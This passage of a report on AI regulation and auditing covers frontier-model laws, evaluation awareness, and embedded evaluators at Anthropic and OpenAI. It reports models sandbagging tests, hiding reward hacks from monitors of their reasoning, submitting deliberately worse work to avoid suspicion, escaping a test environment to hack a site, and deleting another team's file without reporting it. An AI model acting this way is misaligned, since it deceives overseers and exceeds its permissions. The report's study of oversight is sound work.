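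This is compatible with the argument of Stanovsky and colleagues, who say that a theory is necessary but never claim that it is sufficient. It adds the condition that a test result applies to real use only if the tested system behaves like the one sold. Their crash-test example makes this condition easy to miss, because a car can't detect a laboratory test and soften the collision. An AI provider could submit a specially cautious version for testing, or tune its product to recognize the test inputs. Some models may also behave differently in tests without the provider's help, because they can detect that they are being evaluated (evaluation awareness).

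### Tests that are harder to fake

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen with a different kind of test. They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, while the third car mostly stayed within the limit. Californian officials then investigated until the company confessed. In 2017 the EU added road tests to its approval procedure for new cars.

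Road testing makes cheating harder because software that keeps emissions within the limits on any road, at any time, is complying with the rules. In the model described earlier, it makes false compliance harder to maintain and raises the chance of detection. Volkswagen's case suggests that the chance of detection matters more than the size of the penalty. The scandal eventually cost the company more than €30 billion, but the prospect of such a loss did not deter the cheating while discovery seemed unlikely.

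The same approach could work for AI. The simplest step is to vary the test. Suppose there are 100 kinds of fault, and a provider has prepared its system for 80 of them. The system will always pass a fixed test that covers ten of those 80. If an inspector instead draws ten of the 100 at random, the chance that the provider has prepared for all ten is under 10%. Inspectors could also buy access as ordinary customers and test without warning, so that the provider would not know when to substitute a better-behaved version. To cover attacks, they would need to pay skilled people to keep inventing new ones, as Nasr and colleagues did.

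Such tests also have drawbacks. Hidden questions leak once testers have used them a few times, and a robust system can fail by chance when the random sample is small.

Monitoring systems in use avoids the problem of unrealistic inputs. Article 72 of the Act requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale. The Act originally planned a compulsory template for the monitoring plan, but the July amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027. For some systems, including many that companies build on their own general-purpose models, the European Parliament and Council also gave the Commission's AI Office power to order access, inspect premises and appoint independent experts.

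However, monitoring finds only failures that somebody can recognise. A driver notices when a car's brakes fail, but an employer whose hiring tool wrongly rejects a good applicant never finds out how that person would have done in the job.

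## Rules on deceptive and other dangerous capabilities of frontier models

Deception is probably the hardest property that AI law has tried to regulate, because a model that can deceive its developer might also deceive the people who test it. By contrast, a hiring tool that misreads scanned CVs will still do so when an inspector is watching.

The concern applies mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Three laws deal with them directly: Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws mostly require the developer to test the model, manage the risks and write down how it did so. None of them limits how good a model may be at deceiving people.

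### Article 55 and the EU's code

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under *Article 55*, the provider of such a model has to:

- evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented attempts to make it misbehave
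- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with "adequate" cybersecurity.

The duties to mitigate risks and protect the model are property rules, but neither has a threshold. The Act does not specify how far a provider must reduce risks, and "adequate" protection is as vague as the "appropriate" in Article 15. A provider can meet the duty to evaluate its model regardless of the results. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* adds a duty to notify the Commission, which is much easier to check.

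The Commission gave more detail in a voluntary code of practice released in July 2025, separate from the later code on AI labels. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes the code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models. A company that signs the chapter promises to write a safety framework, follow it, keep it up to date, and send the AI Office a report on each model before release. The framework must explain what level of risk the company considers acceptable, and the company may go ahead with a model only if its risks meet that standard. This is close to a property rule, except that the company sets the standard.

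The chapter addresses deception in two ways. Every signatory must assess the risk of losing control of its model, along with the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also test in a way that minimises the chance of the model deceiving its testers, for instance by underperforming on purpose (sandbagging). The drafters left developers to work out how to prevent such deception.

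A company can refuse to sign the Code of Practice, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, get access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The maximum fine is the same as for breaking the Act's labelling duties. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, which is too short to judge how it will use them.

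### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report summarising their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. The law doesn't require any particular test or forbid companies from releasing a model that fails one.

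Some of the law's provisions make empty paperwork riskier. A company breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about the catastrophic risks of its models. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters because they may be the only people who know that a published statement is false.

Under SB 53, developers must also report some deception by a model to the state within 15 days as a "critical safety incident". Deception qualifies if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test built to provoke such deception doesn't count. This is the most specific provision on deceptive models in the three laws, but it is still a reporting rule, and usually only the developer can notice the incident.

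A case from July 2026 shows how much judgement the definition requires. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. If the test was meant to measure hacking skill and not to provoke an escape, the exception for tests might not apply. But somebody would still have to decide whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or only escaped, and whether the episode showed a higher catastrophic risk.

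The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 directly regulated a hidden model property. It would have barred developers from releasing a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law.

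| Law | Duties about the model or its protection | Tests and documents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Mitigate systemic risks; protect the model adequately | Evaluations and incident reports; under the code, also a framework and a report on each model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Only what the developer promises in its own framework | Framework, report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
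| RAISE Act | Only what the developer promises in its own framework | Similar to SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The American penalties are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

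In an early challenge under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that its wording had been ambiguous. Whoever is right, the dispute shows a weakness in requiring companies to keep promises they write themselves, because a company can lower its risk of a penalty by making the wording vague enough to dispute.

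### How testers look for deception

Testers check whether a model *can* deceive people and whether it *will* do so without being told to. To test capability, they instruct the model to deceive, for example by asking it to complete a hidden side task while another AI system monitors its work. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) presents five tests of a model's ability to get around oversight and 11 tests of how well it understands its own situation.

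Evaluators test a model's inclination to deceive by giving it an ordinary task in circumstances where deception would help, then watching what it does. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet take an arithmetic test after it came across a document stating that models scoring above 50% would have their arithmetic skills removed. It got 34% of the answers right, compared with 99% when the document gave it no reason to fail. That model is long out of date, but the experiment shows why a low score on a test of dangerous skills doesn't prove that a model lacks those skills.

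A test in which a model deceives someone is fairly informative, because it shows that the model can deceive. If the model doesn't deceive anyone, it may lack the ability or the tendency to do so, or it may have detected the test. A developer could publish the same truthful report in all three cases.

A language model can learn to recognise a test without anyone programming it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised the emissions test. The model's training data probably includes many articles about AI safety tests, and test scenarios often look artificial, as when the first email a model opens contains proof of a crime. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which automatically scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to score higher. This can teach the model to look for clues about what the scoring system is checking.

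### When a model recognises the test

A simple calculation shows how much evaluation awareness can distort a result. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share q of the situations it believes are real. It recognises a share a of all tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Testers will then observe misbehaviour at a rate of

q × (1 − a)

If a model misbehaves 10% of the time but behaves well in the 80% of tests it recognises, testers will observe misbehaviour in 2% of tests. Running more tests would only measure that 2% more precisely. The tests can also rank two models in the wrong order. A model that misbehaves 20% of the time but recognises 90% of tests would score 2%, while one that misbehaves 5% of the time and recognises 20% of tests would score 4%.

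Anyone who knew a could recover q by dividing the observed rate by (1 − a). In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a separation score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. So models could already recognise many tests in 2025, though less reliably than people.

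In its September 2025 system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model said it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from automated behaviour tests. This count misses any cases where the model noticed but didn't say so. Anthropic also suppressed the internal signals that seemed to represent the idea of being tested, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more in some of the tests. This is better evidence than the count because it suggests that awareness of being tested was partly responsible for the model's good behaviour.

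By February 2026 the problem had interfered with an outside assessment. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model's outputs mentioned the testing so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its real tendencies without substantial further experiments.

Later reports have looked for awareness that the model doesn't put into words. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic finding about Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was thinking about a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. The assessment of chemical and biological risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security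 Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

These percentages don't form a trend, because they come from different models and different kinds of test, and the 5% describes training. They also can't be used as *a* in the formula, because noticing a test doesn't always change what a model does.

Training a model to be more honest can also make it more aware that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. The rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also more often mentioned that it was being tested, and when the researchers experimentally increased this awareness, it took fewer covert actions. Some of the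 improvement may therefore appear only in tests.

### Models that learn to please their grader

Højmark and colleagues, also from Apollo and OpenAI, studied a related problem in July 2026. A model might behave well because it follows its developer's intentions or because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, both kinds of model behave the same way, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

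The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that graders reward completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

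The documents had to describe a conflict because, in earlier trials, the researchers had changed only one party's preference and the models often assumed that everyone else shared it. A model that believed graders liked a certain coding style might then use that style to please the user.

The experiment used two versions of o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its skills and included no safety training:

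| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promises at close to this 87% rate before it read any of the invented documents, so they didn't corrupt an honest model. The second copy mostly stopped breaking its promises once it believed that graders rewarded honesty. A regulator who tested that copy where it expected a grader would have seen a fairly honest model.

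Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They also examined a version of the publicly downloadable model gpt-oss-120b that had learned in training to cheat on tests. This version's behaviour shifted towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the ordinary model.

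The researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks it identified the right target each time. Still, o3 is an old model, and the versions in the study never reached the public. The result supports the claim that reinforcement learning can make a model more attentive to its grader, but it doesn't show how strong this tendency is in current products that have had safety training.

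Most outsiders also can't use the method, because they can't retrain a company's private model on invented documents. A law that requires "state-of-the-art" evaluation could in principle push developers to run such experiments themselves. The paper's other examples suggest that developers have reason to. In one, Anthropic found that one of its Claude Mythos models had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

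### Google's accidental penalty

Anthropic could discover that motive because the model wrote it down. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of cheating or deception.

In October 2026 Google disclosed an accident that shows how this evidence can deteriorate. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could be penalized for discussing a shortcut openly.

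Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words related to such hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks fell by only about 10%, from about 89 to 80. Because the vocabulary fell by 61%, anyone who used it to judge the model would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had grown.

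Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring system no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the drop. But the penalised run was a single small one that didn't contribute to any released model. Its written reasoning was also still useful at the end, when the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

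Written reasoning can be misleading even without such a penalty. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports that models sometimes answered "yes" both to "Is X bigger than Y?" and to "Is Y bigger than X?", with a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one model then in use but was 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 when it reasoned at length, so the problem seemed much smaller in better models.

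The accident shows very clearly that pressure on a visible trace can make the trace less informative while the hidden behaviour continues. It is much weaker evidence about law, because training automatically and repeatedly adjusts a model to raise its score, whereas a law acts on a company whose staff may understand and share the rule's purpose and can face consequences for hiding things.

A badly designed law could still give developers a reason to train away warning signs of deception. If a state required developers to report every case in which a model wrote about deceiving them, a developer could report fewer cases by training the model not to write such things. It would then have fewer warnings of real deception. SB 53 carries only a little of this risk because it limits reports to cases that show a higher catastrophic risk.

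### Comparing models from the outside

Outsiders can measure some hidden behaviour without the developer's help, because it shows in what a model does. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

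Gray Swan tested 20 models. These six show the range:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train their models on them. InternetUA notes that most public data on AI model safety comes from the developers' own evaluations, so even an imperfect independent comparison is valuable.

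Evaluation awareness makes the tracker better at identifying bad models than at certifying good ones, because a model that notices a test is more likely to behave better than worse. A model that cheats in 63% of runs therefore has a serious problem, but one that cheats in 0.8% may be either very reliable or good at recognising tests. The tracker also measures more than deception, since an agent can cheat openly.

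The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, came closer to measuring deception. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Asking a model whether it cheated is an easy way to test its honesty if the tester already has a record of what it did. But the test doesn't show whether a model is honest when there is no such record, which is when honesty matters most.

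### Regulating the developer instead of the model

If a model's dangerous properties are hard to measure, lawmakers could focus on the company that builds it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They propose applying frontier AI rules to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing power. The rules would focus on these companies' procedures and activities, although some could still concern properties of their models.

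Lawmakers have mostly decided which models a law covers by the amount of computation used in training, as a stand-in for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, outperformed many frontier models in maths and coding but would almost certainly have fallen below a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Part of its strength came from using more computation when it answered a question, which a threshold for training computation doesn't measure. They also argue that it is unclear what counts as training computation. A training run may fail and restart, or use data that took another model a lot of computation to generate, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to count as little as possible.

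A law could refer directly to a dangerous property, such as a strong inclination to deceive. But Ball and Ramakrishnan considered such properties too "murky and contested" at the time to determine which models a law covers. They also thought that one of the main purposes of regulation, for now, should be to help governments and the public identify the risks. A law that applies only after someone has demonstrated the danger can't do this.

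The evidence has improved since July 2025. Gray Swan, for example, can now show large, repeatable differences in how often models cheat. But most of the dispute about deception was over whether models behave in artificial experiments as they would in real use, and evaluation awareness (models recognizing that they are being tested) has made that question harder to answer.

Focusing on the developer also covers risks that no test of a finished model would reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention an employee sabotaging safety systems and the theft of secret training methods. They estimate that only five to ten companies in the United States build frontier systems, so there are few to supervise. SB 53 moves partly in this direction by basing its main duties on revenue, though it also keeps a computation threshold.

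The obvious objection is that procedures can be a mere formality. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers a free template for a safety framework, with example wording and placeholders for the company to fill in. The template helps small companies that want to comply, and METR doesn't present it as an ideal framework. But a company could also use it to produce a respectable document without changing how it builds or tests anything. Coglianese and Lazer's worry about planning as a "paper exercise" applies here with some force, because regulators would need to understand frontier AI to tell a good plan from a bad one.

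Outsiders can at least notice when a document is missing. In April 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (a summary of the model's abilities, limits and test results), despite its voluntary promises to publish such information. Google DeepMind replied that the model had gone through testing before release. Journalists could easily confirm that the model card was missing but had no comparable way to check the testing.

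Gray Swan's results also suggest that knowing a model's developer isn't enough to predict how often it cheats. Three of the models in the table come from Google, and their rates of cheating range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The older and cheaper model may have had less safety work. But a regulator who looked only at Google's company-wide procedures would have had no reason to expect such a difference, so rules about developers still need to be combined with tests of individual models.

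Some procedures are nevertheless easier to verify than any property of the finished model. In the case of Google's accident, a tester who could only question the trained model would struggle to discover that a penalty had once applied to its written reasoning, but someone with the training settings and logs could look this up. A rule against penalising written reasoning would therefore be fairly easy to enforce if the inspector had that access, as some of the outside assessors now working inside AI companies might.

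## Outside auditors and what they are allowed to see

How much an outside auditor can find out about an AI system depends largely on what the company lets the auditor see.

### Levels of access

Auditors can have anything from an ordinary user's view of a product to a desk in the company's office.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Public outputs | A fault has happened at least once | How common it is |
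| Unlimited queries | How the system responds to inputs the auditor chooses | Whether ordinary users get the same system |
| Internal scores | How close the system came to giving a different answer | Behaviour on inputs nobody tried |
| Weights | Whether retraining or stronger attacks bring out hidden behaviour | Where that behaviour came from |
| Training data and code | What the company trained the model to do | How the company uses the model |
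| Staff and documents | Whether the company follows its own procedures | Anything that staff hide or don't know |

Internal scores are the probabilities that a language model gives to each possible next word. Suppose a chatbot has a 0.5% chance of starting its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure". An auditor who sends the request 100 times has a 61% chance of never seeing such a reply, but one who can read the scores will see the 0.5% after sending it once.

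Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should at least be able to query a system without limit, which is called "black-box" access. The answers come from the system itself, so a company can't easily dispute them, whereas a document only suggests how the system might behave. Auditors can also run the same test on products built in very different ways, and the company can keep its code and data secret. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

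Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test of a legal presumption, and the choice of presumption can matter more than the data. Suppose a law allows a chatbot to give dangerous advice in at most 5% of risky conversations, and an auditor tests 100 of them. If the law presumes that the firm complies and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly condemning it, the auditor needs at least ten failures to prove a violation. If the law presumes a violation and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly clearing the firm, the firm passes only if there is at most one failure. With two to nine failures, the firm therefore passes only if the law presumes compliance. Testing 10,000 conversations would narrow this disputed range to failure rates between about 4.6% and 5.4%.

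### Whether queries are enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that rigorous audits require more than sending a model inputs and reading its outputs. With the weights, auditors can calculate which change to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of guessing. They can also retrain the model briefly to check for a dangerous skill that it doesn't normally show. With the code, data and internal documents, they can trace a fault to its cause and look for similar ones. To limit leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the company's premises, or through software that runs their analyses without giving them the weights.

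The two papers disagree less than that title suggests. Cen and Alur accept that queries sometimes need supplementing, but they think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, because auditors can't tailor a test to every system and still run it at scale. Their argument is reasonable for thousands of hiring tools, where the auditor calculates a known ratio, but less convincing for a frontier model that may detect that queries come from an auditor.

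For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and the training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send queries, and it failed. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model and four teams, and it can't show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

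Deeper access doesn't guarantee that auditors will find hidden properties either. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and a second team couldn't reliably identify them. Queries failed because the models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Retraining on a single correct example restored the hidden skills, but it sometimes also improved models that hadn't been trained to underperform, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

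### Good answers for the auditor, different behaviour elsewhere

The problems described so far come from the model, but a firm can also cheat deliberately by answering the auditor's queries well and treating everyone else differently.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) examines mathematically how unfair a firm's system could still be without contradicting the firm's answers to an auditor's queries. An audit is "manipulation-proof" if every model that fits those answers has nearly the same level of fairness.

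Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. An auditor asks how the hiring tool would treat 50 of each, and it selects 25 men and 25 women, which looks fair. The firm then switches to a model that gives those 100 people the same answers but selects all the other men and rejects all the other women. The new model selects 475 of the 500 men (95%) and 25 of the 500 women (5%). If the auditor repeats the original queries, the answers will match.

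In general, if the auditor asks about a share *f* of each group and finds equal selection rates, the true rates can still differ by as much as

1 − f

Here *f* is 0.1, so the gap can reach 90 percentage points. To guarantee a gap of no more than 10 points, the auditor would have to ask about at least 90% of the applicants.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a firm's models can fit any data, an auditor has no better strategy than choosing queries at random. The proof assumes that the auditor sees only the model's answers and that the firm can use any model consistent with them.

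The number of queries an auditor needs depends heavily on what the auditor can assume about the patterns a model can fit. Suppose the auditor knew that the tool could only apply a single cut-off to a test score, and that the 1,000 applicants all had different scores. The auditor could then find the cut-off with ten queries, halving the remaining range each time, and calculate both groups' selection rates exactly. Large neural networks are much closer to a model that can fit any pattern of decisions than to one limited to a single cut-off.

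The theorem describes what an audit can guarantee, not what firms usually do. A firm that rejected nearly every woman would lose good applicants and risk a complaint from its own staff. The auditor can also guard against cheating by recording a digital fingerprint of the model before querying it, then checking later that the live system has the same one. The firm can then no longer swap models, so ordinary random sampling works. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points, and a larger sample would reduce it. But checking the live system requires access to the company's computers, so an auditor who can only send queries cannot use this defence.

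### METR's staff at Anthropic

Frontier developers have recently begun to give a few outsiders this kind of access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that testing a finished model shortly before release isn't enough, because a company may use the model internally long before then and much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo also argues that tests of finished models could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose earlier in development.

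Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access that a team from METR began receiving in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR employees have company equipment and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment staff can see. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove material in predefined sensitive categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

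Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners. Bank examiners have similar access but more authority, since a bank can't send them away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

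Anthropic also has a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. The money makes Accenture's position more awkward than METR's. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better.

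### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside assessors employee-level access in September. In November the company agreed terms for a pilot with four organisations, listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR reports in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but reaches the same conclusion.

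The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of OpenAI's agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk staff | Limited to an agreed scope | Agreed list; OpenAI decides on further requests |
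| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in predefined categories | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |

Apollo's six-person team will look for evidence that training rewards models for subverting their developers' controls, and that models attempt this during internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly how the pilot's conditions limited its work. Under one unusual condition, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The condition protects OpenAI from careless remarks by its staff, but it also weakens one of the main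 reasons for embedding evaluators.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the access isn't "employee-level" or even "employee-like". The nonprofit's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will study selected internal tests, many transcripts, and a few models. At least one model is for internal use only, and Transluce can't publish results about it. Transluce will, however, report which access requests OpenAI refused. It takes no payment, though OpenAI pays the computing costs.

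METR has a separate agreement with OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The possibility of a later sale still creates a conflict of interest.

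OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication. No law requires either company to host these teams, so both could decline to renew the arrangements.

### What the assessors have published

The OpenAI pilots are too new to have produced results, but METR's recent work inside the companies shows what such assessments can do.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its conclusion partly on other evidence, including its own tests, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

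In three-week exercises, METR has also attacked the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reports finding several new vulnerabilities in both. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The most ambitious assessment so far appeared on 5 November. Between August and October, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, reviewed internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that about 80% of the increase was due to AI. An outsider who could only query the models could not have made a comparable estimate.

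METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since competitors want to know how a company trains models faster. AP (2026) reported the headline figure that day, but whatever Anthropic's motive, the public has to take most of the reasoning behind that figure on trust.

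METR's right to disclose the redactions matters a lot because the report would have looked complete without it. The redaction right in this assessment covered any non-public information, which sounds broader than the predefined categories in the October announcement, so later reports may lose less to redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

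Bot Mutiny's summary lists other problems that METR disclosed. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

Dependence hasn't made METR agree with everything. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had no veto over this uncomfortable finding.

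### Compulsory audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. Auditors have a legal right to access all relevant data and premises and to question staff.

The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the law limits the relationship. As Cen and Alur note, the same organisation can't audit a platform for more than ten consecutive years. It also can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year, and its fee can't depend on the result. A platform that fails to comply with the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

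Platforms must publish the audit reports, but they can remove confidential information first. The European Commission and the national regulator get the complete version, along with the reasons for each removal. At OpenAI, Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can press the company to act, but it is part of the organisation being assessed.

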